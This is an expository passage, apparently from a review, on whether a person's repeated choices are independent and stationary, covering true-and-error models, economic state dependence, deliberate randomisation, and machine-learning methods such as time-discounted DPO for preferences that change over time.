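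Schramm (2020), in *The individual true and error model*, points out that the model has no notion of utility. In the Bradley–Terry model, two options that are close in utility produce choice probabilities near one half. In the true-and-error model, the same probabilities can come from a high error rate, or from true preferences that favour A in some blocks and B in others. Analysts distinguish these explanations by comparing reversals within blocks with reversals between blocks. The model does not directly measure how strongly someone prefers B.

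### The refit of data from 327 people

In 2007, Birnbaum and Gutierrez asked 327 people to choose between gambles modelled on Tversky's, with prizes 100 times as large. Each person saw ten pairs of gambles, twice each. In 2011, Birnbaum fitted two models to the answers, one pair at a time. One model assumed that a person's two answers to the same pair were independent, and the other assumed that only the errors were independent. Both models have two parameters, so neither has the advantage of extra parameters.

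Independence fit badly for all ten pairs of gambles, with chi-squares from 76.75 to 190.78 against a critical value of 6.63. For one pair, 181 people picked the safer gamble both times, but independence predicts 143. The true-and-error model's chi-square never exceeded 3.72. Its estimated error rates ranged from 4% to 13%, and its estimates of the share of people who truly preferred the safer gamble ranged from 64% to 88%.

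Birnbaum also split the sample by consistency. The 183 people who reversed at most one of their ten answers had estimated error rates of 0 to 4%, and their smallest chi-square for independence was 110.6. This is not surprising, since he had selected these people for repeating themselves. The other 144 are more informative, because selecting people who reversed at least twice makes a violation of independence less likely to appear. Their estimated error rates reached 32%, and independence still failed for nine of the ten pairs. The true-and-error model fitted both groups.

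However, each person took part in only one block, so $p$ here is the share of *people* who truly prefer the safer gamble. The dependence comes from differences between people, as in the earlier example of a population in two halves. The result therefore doesn't show that any one person's answers are dependent.

A good fit to a single question doesn't favour the true-and-error model over i.i.d. answers from people who differ. Suppose each person chooses the safer gamble with a fixed probability $\pi$, independently each time. Safe-then-risky and risky-then-safe each have probability $\pi(1-\pi)$, so the two kinds of reversal are equally common in the pool. The probability of choosing safe twice is the average of $\pi^2$, which is never less than the square of the average of $\pi$. The true-and-error model fits a single question exactly when these two conditions hold. The group version of Birnbaum's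 model is a special case of this i.i.d. model, in which $\pi$ is either $e$ or $1-e$.

The refit does rule out treating many people's answers as if one person had given them. Regenwetter and colleagues had treated these same answers that way in their reanalysis of pooled data sets, and Birnbaum is right to object.

Other data sets with two answers per person to each problem have the same limitation. In the case study in *Bayesian methods for analyzing true-and-error models*, 107 people answered two problems twice each, and 43 of them chose the risky option in one problem and the safe option in the other on both occasions. This consistency could come from stable tastes and i.i.d. errors.

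### Letting one person's preferences drift

To study dependence within a person, an experimenter has to observe that person over many blocks. Birnbaum and Bahra (2012), in *Separating response variability from structural inconsistency*, apply the model to such data. The equations stay the same, but $p$ becomes the share of one person's blocks in which they truly prefer B. If $p$ lies strictly between 0 and 1, that person's answers are dependent.

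The basic model ignores the order of the blocks, so someone who prefers A for eight blocks and B for the next twelve gets the same likelihood as someone who alternates unpredictably in the same proportions. Birnbaum doubts that people pick a new set of preferences for every block, because he finds that answers in neighbouring blocks resemble each other more than answers in distant ones. In 2011 he suggested that some parameter of a person's decision-making drifts.

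He illustrates it with the first set of gambles from the Illinois experiment, labelled from A, the safest, to E, the longest shot. Let the value of a gamble be its prize times a weight that depends on the chance $q$ of winning:

$$w(q) = \frac{2}{3}\cdot\frac{q^{\gamma}}{q^{\gamma}+(1-q)^{\gamma}}.$$

Lowering $\gamma$ flattens the curve, so small chances gain weight relative to larger ones, and the person gradually comes to like long shots more. When $\gamma$ falls from 0.7 to 0.4, the weight of E's 7/24 chance rises by about 18%, but the weight of A's 11/24 chance rises by less than 3%.

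| $\gamma$ | Preference order | Pairs reversed since the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | A, B, C, D, E | 0 of 10 |
| 0.6 | B, C, A, D, E | 2 |
| 0.5 | D, C, E, B, A | 8 |
| 0.4 | E, D, C, B, A | 10 |

A smooth change in one number, $\gamma$, has reversed the whole order, and the person had a clear and transitive ranking at every point. Most of the reversals come in the middle of the drift, so a change in $\gamma$ of the same size can affect the observed choices more there than near either end.

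Birnbaum and Wan turn this idea into a full model with three parts. The first is a theory of decision-making, which determines which sets of true preferences a person can have. The second is a Markov process, in which the probability of each set of preferences in the next session depends only on the set the person has now. The third is the error model, which connects true preferences to answers.

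In one version, the person compares Birnbaum and Wan's three gambles from earlier, in which the prize falls from A ($100) to C ($84) as the odds improve. A weighting parameter has four possible values, which give the rankings ABC, BAC, BCA and CBA, in that order. Between sessions, the person moves to each neighbouring ranking with probability 0.1 and otherwise keeps the same ranking. In the long run, each ranking holds in a quarter of sessions, but getting from ABC to CBA takes at least three moves.

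Birnbaum and Wan simulated 10,000 sessions from this process with a 10% error rate. The true-and-error model recovered the error rate to the nearest percentage point and the share of each ranking to within two points. Software for fitting Markov processes then recovered the transition probabilities to within about 0.01. They also simulated two people with the same long-run mix of preferences, one who tended to keep the same preferences between sessions and one who drew new preferences each session. The basic model gave nearly identical estimates for both, so distinguishing them required analysing successive sessions.

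These simulations show that the method works when given an enormous amount of data from a process that satisfies its assumptions. They aren't evidence that people behave this way. For a real test, Birnbaum and Wan propose that students come to the laboratory for one hour a week for 20 weeks and complete ten short sessions each time. That would yield 200 sessions per person, more than any study they knew of in 2020 had collected.

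The extension still assumes stationarity. Transition probabilities and error rates stay constant over time, so a person who becomes more careful with practice or more careless with fatigue violates the model. Birnbaum and Wan suggest giving half of the students a course on decision-making to see whether their transition probabilities change.

### The dispute over whether the model is testable

Cha and colleagues criticised the true-and-error model in 2013, before the Markov version was fully developed. They begin with what they call the standard version, which they find in ten or more published papers. It assumes that a person has one fixed set of preferences for the whole experiment and makes independent errors at constant rates. The probability of choosing B is then always $1-e$ or always $e$, so the person's answers are i.i.d. If that is the model, Birnbaum cannot criticise others for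 assuming i.i.d. answers.

Birnbaum replies that this is the special case in which $p$ is 0 or 1, and that he had explicitly allowed people to differ from one another and to change between blocks. The covariance above is indeed zero only in that case. But Cha and colleagues have a point about the earlier papers, many of which used one block per person. For a single person in a single block, the model does make repeated answers i.i.d. Birnbaum and Gutierrez had even suggested that each person might have only one pattern of true preferences, an idea that Birnbaum gave up after experiments with many blocks. The disagreement is partly about whether "independent" refers to one person or to a pool of people.

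Their next argument is that the version in which preferences do change explains nothing, because it can fit any record of choices perfectly. The analyst only has to set every error rate to zero and assume that, on each trial, the person truly preferred whatever they chose. A model with one fixed preference has the same problem if the errors may depend on each other, because the analyst can then count every choice that contradicts that preference as an error.

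This is correct, and Birnbaum's model avoids the problem only by assuming that errors are independent and that preferences may change between blocks but not within them. Under these assumptions, his invented data sets show that the model can fail even when the answers violate independence. So the claim that a true-and-error model with changing preferences must be untestable is wrong, although the objection does succeed if the model is used without blocks.

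Cha and colleagues consider the blocks arbitrary, since the experimenter decides where each one ends and the participant has no way of knowing. In the Illinois data, the blocks would also overlap in time. One participant saw a pair of gambles for the second time on trial 36, before two other pairs in the same set had appeared. Treating each round of ten pairs as a block would mean assuming that on trial 36 the participant could already have new preferences about the repeated pair, while still applying the old ones to the two pairs yet to come.

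Birnbaum replies that such an experiment was unsuitable for his model because it had no repetitions within a block. He recommends separating the blocks with about 50 trials of other questions, or running them on different days. This removes the overlap, but it doesn't give the participant a reason to change their mind during the break instead of just before it.

The last objection is about sample size. The Illinois experiment had only 20 rounds per person for each set of gambles, far too few for the usual tests on 1,024 response patterns. Asking every question twice per block, as Birnbaum wants, raises the number of patterns to $2^{20}$, over a million.

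Birnbaum deals with this by analysing fewer questions at a time. With three questions asked twice, he reduces the 64 patterns to 16 by recording only the first three answers and whether the person repeated all three. This gives 15 free frequencies and ten free parameters, so the test has five degrees of freedom. An analyst can also estimate each question's error rate by cross-tabulating its two answers separately. This loses information, and the single-question tables can't detect correlated errors.

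Schramm tested the reduced analysis in simulations and found that the test Birnbaum recommends is too conservative. It rejects true hypotheses less often than its nominal 5% and so misses real violations. Using all 64 patterns gave better estimates. In one set of simulations with 12 blocks per person, the mean squared error of the estimated pattern probabilities was 0.0242 for the reduced data and 0.0173 for the full data. Even the lower figure corresponds to a typical error of about 0.13, which is large when eight probabilities have to add up to 1. With 24 blocks, this error falls to about 0.10.

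So the objection about sample size still holds in practice, though not in principle. Birnbaum conceded in 2013 that nobody yet had data from one person comparable to his invented example of 200 blocks, and that one might want even more. Most of the published support for the model came from group data.

### When preferences change inside a block

An analyst can call a reversal an error only by assuming that preferences do not change within a block. Suppose a person never makes errors but changes their mind between the two showings in 20% of blocks, half the time from A to B and half the time from B to A. In 30% of blocks they choose A twice, and in 50% they choose B twice. These proportions match the table from Birnbaum's example, so fitting the model would again give an error rate of 11%, although the true rate is zero, and no amount of data on a single question could reveal the mistake.

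Birnbaum and Wan checked whether three questions do better. They simulated six processes in which the person's preferences could change between the first and second set of answers in a session, with the same probabilities as between sessions. The model's misfit ranged from 277 to 8,681, against a critical value of 71, so the test detected the violation every time.

They had 10,000 sessions, though. When the model is true, the misfit averages about 53, and the excess over that grows in proportion to the number of sessions. With the proposed study's 200 sessions per person, the expected misfit would be roughly 57 in the mildest of the six cases and 226 in the most severe, so the test would usually miss the mildest case and detect the most severe. Slow drift is probably the harder kind to detect, because a small step along a series of rankings may reverse only one answer, just as an error does.

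The choices of the 327 people suggest that something may have changed within a session. Across the ten pairs, people switched from the risky gamble to the safe one 294 times and from safe to risky 233 times. Under the model, these totals should differ only by chance. No single pair shows a significant imbalance, but eight of the ten lean in the same direction. An ordinary significance test on the totals would be misleading, since each person contributes ten pairs and their reversals may be related. Still, one would expect this pattern if some people became slightly more cautious during the session.

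Birnbaum doesn't claim that the assumption is exactly true. He and Wan compare it to Eratosthenes treating the sun's rays as parallel in order to measure the Earth. In 2011 he had already suggested that an analyst might use the data to estimate on which trials preferences changed. He describes a more general model in which true preferences can change at any point in the study. Its special cases include the i.i.d. version of the linear order model, in which a person draws a new ranking on every trial and makes no errors, and the true-and-error model, in which true preferences can change only at the start of a block.

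On this reading, the two camps disagree about how quickly preferences change. An experimenter can make Birnbaum's assumption more plausible by using shorter blocks, but this puts the two showings of a question closer together, so people are more likely to remember and repeat their first answer. The errors are then no longer independent, and the model counts mistakes repeated from memory as true preferences.

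## The view that earlier choices and experience change later ones

Regenwetter and Birnbaum space out repeated questions so that one answer is unlikely to influence the next. Economists who study jobs, shopping or voting can't space out the choices people make, and they often want to measure this influence. A shopper may get used to a brand and come to like it. A diner may try a restaurant, learn that the food is good and go back. Some people repeat an answer to be consistent, some switch for variety, and some deliberately mix their answers because they would rather not depend on a single option.

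Economists call it state dependence when an earlier choice or experience itself changes the probability of a later choice. But lasting differences between people can produce very similar data. Heckman (1981), in *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, gives the example that people who have been unemployed are more likely to be unemployed again. Phelps argued that unemployment deprives people of valuable work experience, so a short-term policy to create jobs could lower unemployment for years. Cripps and Tarling assumed that some people are more prone to unemployment than others, in which case the same policy would have no lasting effect. Heckman calls the pattern "true" state dependence under Phelps's explanation and "spurious" state dependence under Cripps and Tarling's.

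### Two populations and a third choice

In the earlier population, half the people choose A with probability 0.9 each time and the other half with probability 0.1. Now suppose that in a second population, everyone first chooses A with probability 0.5 and then repeats their last choice with probability 0.82. In both populations, 41% of people choose A twice, 41% choose B twice, 9% choose A then B, and 9% choose B then A, so no analysis of two choices per person can distinguish them.

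A third choice can:

| Sequence | Divided population | Repeating population |
|---|---|---|
| AAA, BBB | 0.365 each | 0.336 each |
| AAB, ABB, BAA, BBA | 0.045 each | 0.074 each |
| ABA, BAB | 0.045 each | 0.016 each |

After a person chooses A and then B, the third choice is A with probability $0.045/0.09 = 0.5$ in the divided population. People in both halves choose A then B equally often, since $0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.1 \times 0.9$, so these two choices don't indicate which half a person belongs to. In the repeating population, each choice depends only on the previous one, and the probability that the third choice is A is 0.18.

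If each person's answers are i.i.d., the sequences AAB, ABA and BAA must be equally common, however much people differ. Survey data used by Heckman allow a rough check. They record whether 332 married women aged 30 to 44 worked for pay in 1968, 1969 and 1970. Of the women who worked in exactly two of the three years, 24 worked in the first two, 20 in the last two, and only five in the first and third. Fixed probabilities and independent years would give about 16 in each group.

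The same repetition can arise when earlier choices have no effect on later ones, so it does not show that working one year makes a woman more likely to work the next. Suppose everyone has a favourite option and always chooses it. Before each new occasion, a person keeps the same favourite with probability 0.64 and otherwise picks one by tossing a coin, which may land on the old favourite. The probability of choosing the same option again is $0.64 + 0.36 \times 0.5 = 0.82$, so this population and the repeating population produce identical data for any number of choices. Heckman describes processes of this kind with an urn whose contents someone partly replaces at random after each draw, whatever colour came out. He concluded that such a process better explained the younger women's choices. Their recent work had no detectable effect on whether they worked now, but unmeasured influences on their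 decisions persisted, with a correlation of about 0.89 from one year to the next.

Real state dependence can also pass the order test. Suppose an urn starts with one A ball and one B ball, and each ball drawn is put back with another of the same colour. AAB has probability $\frac12 \cdot \frac23 \cdot \frac14 = \frac1{12}$, and ABA and BAA each have probability $\frac12 \cdot \frac13 \cdot \frac12 = \frac1{12}$. A population of people whose fixed probabilities of choosing A are spread evenly between 0 and 1 gives the same figures. Gelastopoulos and colleagues prove this kind of equivalence.

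We can therefore use the third choice to tell the divided population from the repeating one, but not to determine in general whether past choices affect later ones. An intervention would be more informative. For example, a shop could send a coupon for brand A to randomly selected customers and compare their purchases with everyone else's after the coupon expires. The customers who received the coupon should continue to buy more of A if buying it creates a taste for it, but not if tastes only drift.

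### Panel models

Without an experiment, economists usually turn to panel data, which follow many people over several occasions. Let $y_{it}$ be 1 if person $i$ chooses A on occasion $t$ and 0 otherwise. A simple panel model is

$$\log\frac{P(y_{it}=1)}{P(y_{it}=0)} = \alpha_i + \beta x_{it} + \gamma\, y_{i,t-1}.$$

The parameter $\alpha_i$ is person $i$'s lasting taste for A. The variable $x_{it}$ is something measurable, such as a price, and $\gamma$ is the effect of having chosen A last time. If $\gamma$ is zero and $x$ never changes, each person's answers are i.i.d. Wilcox takes a similar approach in the laboratory, testing whether the previous choice helps predict the next one.

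Leaving out $\alpha_i$ can badly bias the estimate of $\gamma$. In the divided population, the log-odds of choosing A are about 1.5 after an A and −1.5 after a B, so a model with a single intercept estimates $\gamma \approx 3$ when the true value is zero.

Estimating a separate $\alpha_i$ for each person works badly when the records are short. Suppose some people chose A on two of three occasions, and that AAB, ABA and BAA are equally common among them, as they are without state dependence. A follows A in two of four cases, but it follows B in both cases. These people therefore appear to seek variety once the analyst has accounted for each person's overall liking for A. A common alternative is to average the likelihood over the population, as mixed logit models do.

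This also creates the initial-conditions problem. People usually have a history before recording starts, so their first recorded choice depends on $\alpha_i$ too. Suppose an analyst knows that the divided population has two equal halves but assumes the first recorded choice is unrelated to which half a person belongs to. The analyst expects half of the people who started with A to choose it again. In fact 82% do, because 90% of the people who started with A come from the half that likes it. The model can close this gap only by raising $\gamma$.

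Longer records reduce the error, because later choices also carry information about $\alpha_i$, but the improvement can be slow. Simonov, Dubé and colleagues (2019) studied the problem in *State-Dependent Demand Estimation with Initial Conditions Correction*, using simulations and real shopping records. They found that common shortcuts for handling the first choice could bias the estimate of state dependence by a factor of 2 to 2.5, even in fairly long panels. They propose estimating the unknown starting states along with the model's other parameters.

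Heckman's estimates for 198 women aged 45 to 59 show how much differences between people can alter the estimated effect of past work. When he ignored lasting differences between the women, each recent year of work had an estimated effect of 1.46 on a scale where unmeasured influences have a standard deviation of 1. For a woman otherwise equally likely to work or not, that effect would raise the probability of working to 93%. Allowing for unmeasured differences cut the estimate to 0.136, which would raise the probability to only 55%. In his preferred version, in which the unmeasured influences drift, the estimate was 0.27. The evidence that the effect is above zero was modest, reaching the 5% significance level only if the unmeasured influences varied equally from year to year.

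He also used the models to forecast whether the same women would work from 1971 to 1973. In those years 96 of them never worked and 76 worked every year. A model with neither heterogeneity nor an effect of recent work predicted about 36 and 37. Adding the effect of recent work while still ignoring heterogeneity raised the chi-square misfit from 222 to 4,419, so a lagged choice is evidently a poor substitute for a person-specific parameter.

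Researchers disagree about why supermarket shoppers keep buying the same brand. Shoppers may become loyal, meaning that buying a brand makes them like it more. They may find it a nuisance to search through the alternatives. Or they may still be learning, knowing how good their usual brand is but unsure about the rest, in which case their attachment should weaken as they try other brands. Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi (2010), in *State dependence and alternative explanations for consumer inertia*, found that their purchase data fitted loyalty but not search or learning. The cause matters for pricing because a company has more reason to discount a brand today if buying it makes people like it more later. The same three economists later worked with Simonov on the initial-conditions problem, so it seems wise to be more cautious about the size of any loyalty effect than about its existence.

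Some models don't separate the two explanations. *A Statistical Framework for Learning Preferences from the Past* (Sadhukhan, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) takes a model of how ants choose between paths and applies it to users of shops and streaming services. The probability that a user picks an option is $h(R)$, where $h$ is any non-decreasing function and $R$ is that option's share of the user's past choices, weighted by something like money spent or time watched. The model assumes that all users follow the same process. If it were fitted to the divided population, the estimated $h$ would be increasing, because a person with many past As probably belongs to the half that likes A. The fitted model might still predict the next choice quite well, but it would poorly predict the effect of the service pushing people towards A, since this wouldn't change anyone's taste.

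### What a past choice reveals

Frick, Iijima and Strzalecki (2019), in *Dynamic Random Utility*, work out which patterns are possible when past choices have no effect on the person at all. In their model, people know their own utilities and always choose the best option. Only the analyst is uncertain. Utilities may change over time and may be correlated from one occasion to the next. If $U_t(A)$ is the utility of A on occasion $t$, then

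$$P(A \text{ on occasion } 2 \mid A \text{ on occasion } 1) = P\big(U_2(A) > U_2(B) \mid U_1(A) > U_1(B)\big).$$

For example, someone who voted Republican in 2016 was more likely to do so again in 2020, because the earlier vote reveals political preferences that tend to last, even if voting did not change them.

Such a model can produce a great deal of dependence, but not every kind. One of its axioms concerns options that turn out to be irrelevant. For example, suppose two shops have customers with the same mix of preferences. In the first week, both sell non-organic milk and one organic brand, and one shop also sells a second organic brand. Non-organic milk makes up 80% of sales in both. The following week, both shops sell only non-organic milk and the first organic brand.

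Non-organic milk has the same share in both shops, so none of its buyers in the shop with two brands would have bought the second organic brand if they had seen it. Buyers of non-organic milk must therefore have the same preferences in both shops, and they should make the same choices in the second week. If they do not, merely seeing the extra brand has affected them, which psychologists call a mere exposure effect.

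This axiom cannot detect a habit, because the buyers in both shops have drunk the same milk, but an axiom about lotteries can. Suppose people choose between two vouchers. One gives coffee with probability $\lambda$ and tea otherwise, and the other gives juice with probability $\lambda$ and tea otherwise. The chance of tea is the same either way, so anyone who maximises expected utility takes the coffee voucher exactly when they prefer coffee to juice, whatever the value of $\lambda$. Among those who take the coffee voucher, the share who choose coffee over tea the next day should therefore not depend on $\lambda$, unless drinking coffee changes their tastes. If drinking coffee creates a taste for it, the share will rise with $\lambda$, because more of them got coffee the day before.

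Many real lotteries give different outcomes to people who made the same choice. Frick and colleagues discuss oversubscribed schools that allocate places at random, so that parents who made the same application get places at different schools. If those parents later choose differently from the same list of after-school programmes, the schools have probably influenced them. The basic model doesn't allow for this influence, but Frick and colleagues describe an extension that does, by recording what people consumed as well as what they chose.

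They also identify a restriction on the choices of people who are learning about a taste that never changes. If such a person chooses A over B today, they expect A to be better. New information may change their mind, but it cannot be certain to do so, because then they should have changed their mind already. So there must be some chance that they will choose A again from the same pair. Someone who always switches because they want variety violates this condition. Machine-learning researchers have also built models of people who learn what they like while an algorithm observes them.

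The voucher test depends on expected utility, in which a lottery's value is the weighted average of its outcomes' values. But some people may prefer a lottery to any of its outcomes.

### Choosing both on purpose

In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2017) tested this by asking people the same question three times in a row and telling them in advance that it would be repeated, a design other experimenters avoid.

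Their 80 subjects, undergraduates in Los Angeles, first made 40 choices between lotteries, answering ten questions four times each. The repetitions were far apart and came without warning. On one of the four occasions, subjects could also pay one token, worth five cents, to have their choice made by a simulated coin flip. Later they answered seven of the ten questions three times in a row. The computer paid out one randomly selected round from the two parts together, so nobody could collect winnings from several lotteries.

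In three of the ten questions, one lottery was better whatever happened, or at least offered better odds of every prize. In another three, one lottery was clearly more attractive. The remaining four were hard. For instance, one offered a choice between an even chance of 10 or 90 tokens and a safer lottery that paid 32, 45, 45 or 56 with equal probability. Almost all the switching occurred in the hard questions:

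| Subjects who changed their answer at least once | Repetitions far apart | Repetitions in a row |
|---|---|---|
| One lottery dominates | 6% | 0% |
| One lottery clearly better | 3% | 6% |
| Hard questions | 90% | 70% |
| Any question | 90% | 71% |

Carelessness probably doesn't explain why subjects switched answers when the same question was repeated in a row. On hard questions, they typically spent seven seconds on the first showing and two seconds on each of the next two, about the time needed to move the mouse. They seem to have decided on all three answers at the start. Agranov and Ortoleva later asked subjects why they had switched. Of those who had switched in this part and gave replies that could be classified, 79% gave a deliberate reason, usually hedging or diversification, 12% said they had changed their mind, and nobody said it was a mistake.

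Under expected utility, this behaviour has no benefit. Choosing A twice and B once gives a two-thirds chance of playing A and a one-third chance of playing B, which is worth $\frac23 U(A) + \frac13 U(B)$. That can never exceed the larger of $U(A)$ and $U(B)$. Agranov and Ortoleva explain the switching with a model in which a person has several utility functions and evaluates every lottery cautiously:

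$$V(p) = \min_{v}\; v^{-1}\big(\mathbb{E}_p[v]\big).$$

For each utility function $v$, the person finds the sure amount that is as good as lottery $p$, then values the lottery at the lowest of these amounts. Suppose A is worth $10 under one utility function and $4 under another, while B is worth $4 under the first and $10 under the second. Each option then has a value of $4. A coin toss between them is worth between $4 and $10 under both functions, so the person prefers the coin toss to either option.

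A person who randomises deliberately can violate independence without any change of preference. For example, someone who wants a two-thirds chance of A might answer A twice and B once, in random order. The probability of choosing A is $\frac23$ on every occasion, so stationarity holds. But after two As, the next answer is certain to be B. Three independent answers with the same probabilities would all match in $\left(\frac23\right)^3 + \left(\frac13\right)^3 = \frac13$ of cases, while this person's three answers never do. If the same person rolled a die to choose each answer, the answers would be i.i.d. Whether deliberate randomisation breaks independence therefore depends on whether people keep track of their earlier answers.

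Models that leave out this motive can give misleading results. An analyst using the Bradley–Terry model would interpret two As for every B as a utility gap of 0.69, although the person likes the mixture better than either option alone. The true-and-error model also fails to fit someone who answers A once and B once in every block. It puts the chance of a reversal within a block at no more than one half, because no error rate between 0 and 1 gives a higher chance.

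The experiment has some weaknesses as evidence about motives. Telling people that a question will appear three times may suggest that they ought to vary their answers. Reasons given afterwards can be rationalisations, and one subject, who wanted to "increase my chances of getting more tokens with varied options", might have misunderstood the payment rule. Agranov and Ortoleva also assumed that utilities stay the same across consecutive repetitions, but they acknowledge that their data cannot exclude random utilities that change even between these.

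The coin is better evidence on this last point, because someone who maximizes expected utility would never pay for it, however often their utilities changed. Yet 29% of subjects paid at least once. The fee was small, though, and 8% of subjects paid it on a question where one lottery was clearly better, so curiosity may account for some of these choices. When the prizes were ten times as large and there was only one question, 13 of 26 Caltech students still changed their answer. In similar short experiments, 34% of subjects switched between payments at different dates and 42% between ways of dividing money among three people.

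It is less clear how much of the variation between distant repetitions is deliberate. Subjects who switched answers when a question was repeated in a row were also more likely to switch when its repetitions were far apart, but for hard questions the difference was only 14 percentage points. About 23% of subjects switched only when the repetitions were far apart, as one would expect from changing preferences or errors. Hidden repetitions also make it difficult to keep track of a planned mixture of answers.

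Later work has found the same behaviour elsewhere. *Deliberately Stochastic* (2018), a theoretical paper, develops the idea that people choose their own randomness and cites a study of German university admissions by Dwenger and colleagues. Applicants had to submit several rankings of universities at the same time, of which only one would count. A significant fraction submitted contradictory rankings, even when they had no strategic reason to. Since they submitted everything at once, their tastes are unlikely to have changed between rankings. Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli (2025), in *Beyond Noise*, replicated the persistent switching between lotteries and found that neither task difficulty nor cognitive load could explain it. People randomised more when prominent features of the lotteries, such as the probabilities of the best and worst outcomes, favoured different options.

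## The view that a model should track changing preferences

Economists fit panel models to find out why a person's choices change. Machine-learning researchers often have the more practical aim of giving people what they want now, and last year's choices may be a poor guide to that. Ortega and Stocker trained their subjects before the test so that choice probabilities would settle. Researchers who favour tracking instead allow the probabilities to change and try to learn from the changes.

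### Learning from someone who is still learning

Giles and Chan (2020) gave an early version of this view in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*. They studied inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine watches someone perform a task and infers what that person wants. Most such methods assume that the person behaves the same way throughout, even though people get quicker with practice, discover which music they like by listening to it, and misunderstand labelling instructions until they have seen some examples.

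In Giles and Chan's model, the demonstrator's preferences stay fixed and only their knowledge changes. This change makes their choices non-stationary, because someone who learns which button delivers apples will start to press it either more or less often.

The machine begins with several hypotheses $\theta$ about what the demonstrator wants. It then observes a series of trajectories $\tau_1, \dots, \tau_n$, each of which is one attempt at the task from start to finish, and applies Bayes' rule:

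$$P(\theta \mid \tau_1, \dots, \tau_n) \propto P(\theta) \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(\tau_i \mid \theta, \tau_1, \dots, \tau_{i-1}).$$

A stationary model assumes that, given the demonstrator's preferences, the probability of each trajectory doesn't depend on the earlier ones. Giles and Chan keep this dependence and use a theory of learning to calculate the probabilities. For each hypothesis about the demonstrator's preferences, the machine simulates a learner who has those preferences. After every trajectory, it calculates how likely this learner would have been to act as the demonstrator did, and adjusts the probability of the hypothesis. It then gives the simulated learner the demonstrator's latest experience, valued according to the hypothesis, so that the learner is up to date for the next trajectory.

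A small example shows why a change in behaviour can be informative. A person has two buttons. Button A delivers an apple with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and otherwise a banana, and button B does the reverse. The machine isn't told which fruit the person likes. Let the liked fruit be worth 1 and the other −1, and let the log-odds of pressing A be twice the difference between the values the person expects from A and B.

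An apple lover who already knows what each button does presses A 96% of the time when $\varepsilon = 0.1$, but only 69% of the time when $\varepsilon = 0.4$. At $\varepsilon = 0.5$ the buttons are equivalent, so anyone who knows this presses each half the time, and the machine can't infer which fruit they like from any number of presses.

A newcomer expects nothing from either button and presses one at random. Suppose they press A and get an apple. An apple lover now expects 1 from A and presses it again with probability 0.88, while a banana lover does so with probability 0.12. The second press is informative because it is a reaction to the first fruit. If the machine initially assigned equal probability to both preferences, a second press of A raises the probability that the newcomer prefers apples to 88%, whatever the value of $\varepsilon$.

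Giles and Chan found the same trade-off in a larger simulated task. Learners revealed more than experienced demonstrators when both chose fairly randomly, and less when both chose consistently.

They also tested what happens when the machine has the wrong model of the demonstrator. The task was to move around a five-by-five grid with one hole and two reward squares. Each reward could be worth a whole number from 0 to 4, which gave 25 hypotheses, each with a prior probability of 4%. They ran each kind of mismatch 150 times. When the demonstrator was learning but the machine assumed a stationary one, the true hypothesis had a probability barely above 4% after 181 trajectories. When the machine treated an experienced demonstrator as a learner, the probability of the true hypothesis was also barely above the prior.

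The stationary model made its worst inferences from a learner's early trajectories and improved as the learner's behaviour settled. This supports the practice of training people before collecting data. Including a theory of learning in the model mattered more than getting that theory exactly right. In a further test, a parameter between 0 and 1 set how much learners relied on the rewards that actually followed an action rather than on their own estimates. When its true value was 0.5, the machine could assume any value from 0 to 0.8 and still give the true hypothesis a probability of at least 20%.

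All of these demonstrators were computer simulations, and the machine was always given the correct level of randomness in their choices. The test shows that wrongly assuming stationarity can ruin an inference. It is not evidence that people learn this way, or that they change enough during a typical study for the problem to arise.

### Windows, discounts and memories

Later work mostly lets the preferences themselves change, usually without a theory of how they change. The simplest method is a sliding window. The analyst fits the usual model to the last $w$ comparisons and drops the oldest whenever a new one arrives.

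A related method is to restart the learning process periodically. *Learning User Preferences in Non-Stationary Environments* (Huleihel, Pal and Shayevitz, 2021) describes a recommender system that groups users with similar ratings and predicts each user's tastes from the rest of the group, so one person's change of taste can spoil other people's recommendations. The algorithm restarts at fixed intervals and groups everyone again. Between restarts, it occasionally tests whether anyone has moved to a different group. If someone has, it stops tailoring recommendations to them until the next restart.

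A window counts each comparison fully until the day it drops out. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, instead let old comparisons fade. Let $t_k$ be the time step of comparison $k$ and $T$ the present. The training loss for a reward model becomes

$$L_T(r) = -\sum_{k} \gamma^{\,T-t_k-1} \log \sigma\!\left( r(x_k, y_k^+) - r(x_k, y_k^-) \right), \qquad 0<\gamma<1.$$

Apart from the constant $1/N$, this is the earlier Bradley–Terry loss with a weight on each comparison, and it approaches the ordinary loss as $\gamma$ approaches 1. Here $r$ represents people's preferences at time $T$, so the method uses old answers as evidence about current preferences but gives them less weight as they age.

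Son and colleagues set $\gamma = 0.95$ in several experiments, so a comparison's weight halves about every 13.5 time steps. A comparison from the latest step has weight 1, one that is ten steps older has weight $0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$, and one that is 50 steps older has weight of about 0.08.

They apply these weights to direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a language model on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. The score of a response is instead

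$$\tau \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

up to a term that cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. Here $\pi$ is the probability of the response under the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ its probability under a fixed reference model, and $\tau$ a constant.

The method needs a limit on the total amount that preferences change, but not a description of how they change. Son and colleagues prove that, for a given limit, the expected shortfall in reward is at most proportional to $n^{-1/4}$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons. Comparable guarantees for unchanging preferences are proportional to $n^{-1/2}$. Halving the bound on this shortfall therefore takes 16 times as much data instead of four times.

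They tested the method on Llama 2, a 2023 language model, with artificial changes in preference. In one test, the answers to survey questions shifted over 100 time steps from typical American opinions to typical German, Japanese or Brazilian ones. The weighted method predicted more than 60% of current preferences correctly, compared with about 55% for ordinary DPO. In another test, one reward model labelled the early comparisons and a different one labelled the late ones. The weighted method's advantage reached 20 percentage points when the switch came late and affected most comparisons. Adding the date to the prompt so that the language model could infer the trend made no meaningful difference.

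These experiments show that the method recovers from large shifts, but Son and colleagues built those shifts into the data. They also selected survey answers on which the two countries differed by at least 20 percentage points. The experiments do not measure how much real people's preferences change between recording and use.

By 2026, researchers were also building assistants that keep a written record of one person's preferences and revise it. Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, give the example of Kate, who asks for her favourite drink. The assistant's record is empty, so it asks which drink she means and notes down Coke. The next day it brings Coke again, but Kate says she prefers tea when she is sleepy, and it adds this to the record. On the third day it brings tea, and Kate says she now prefers coffee.

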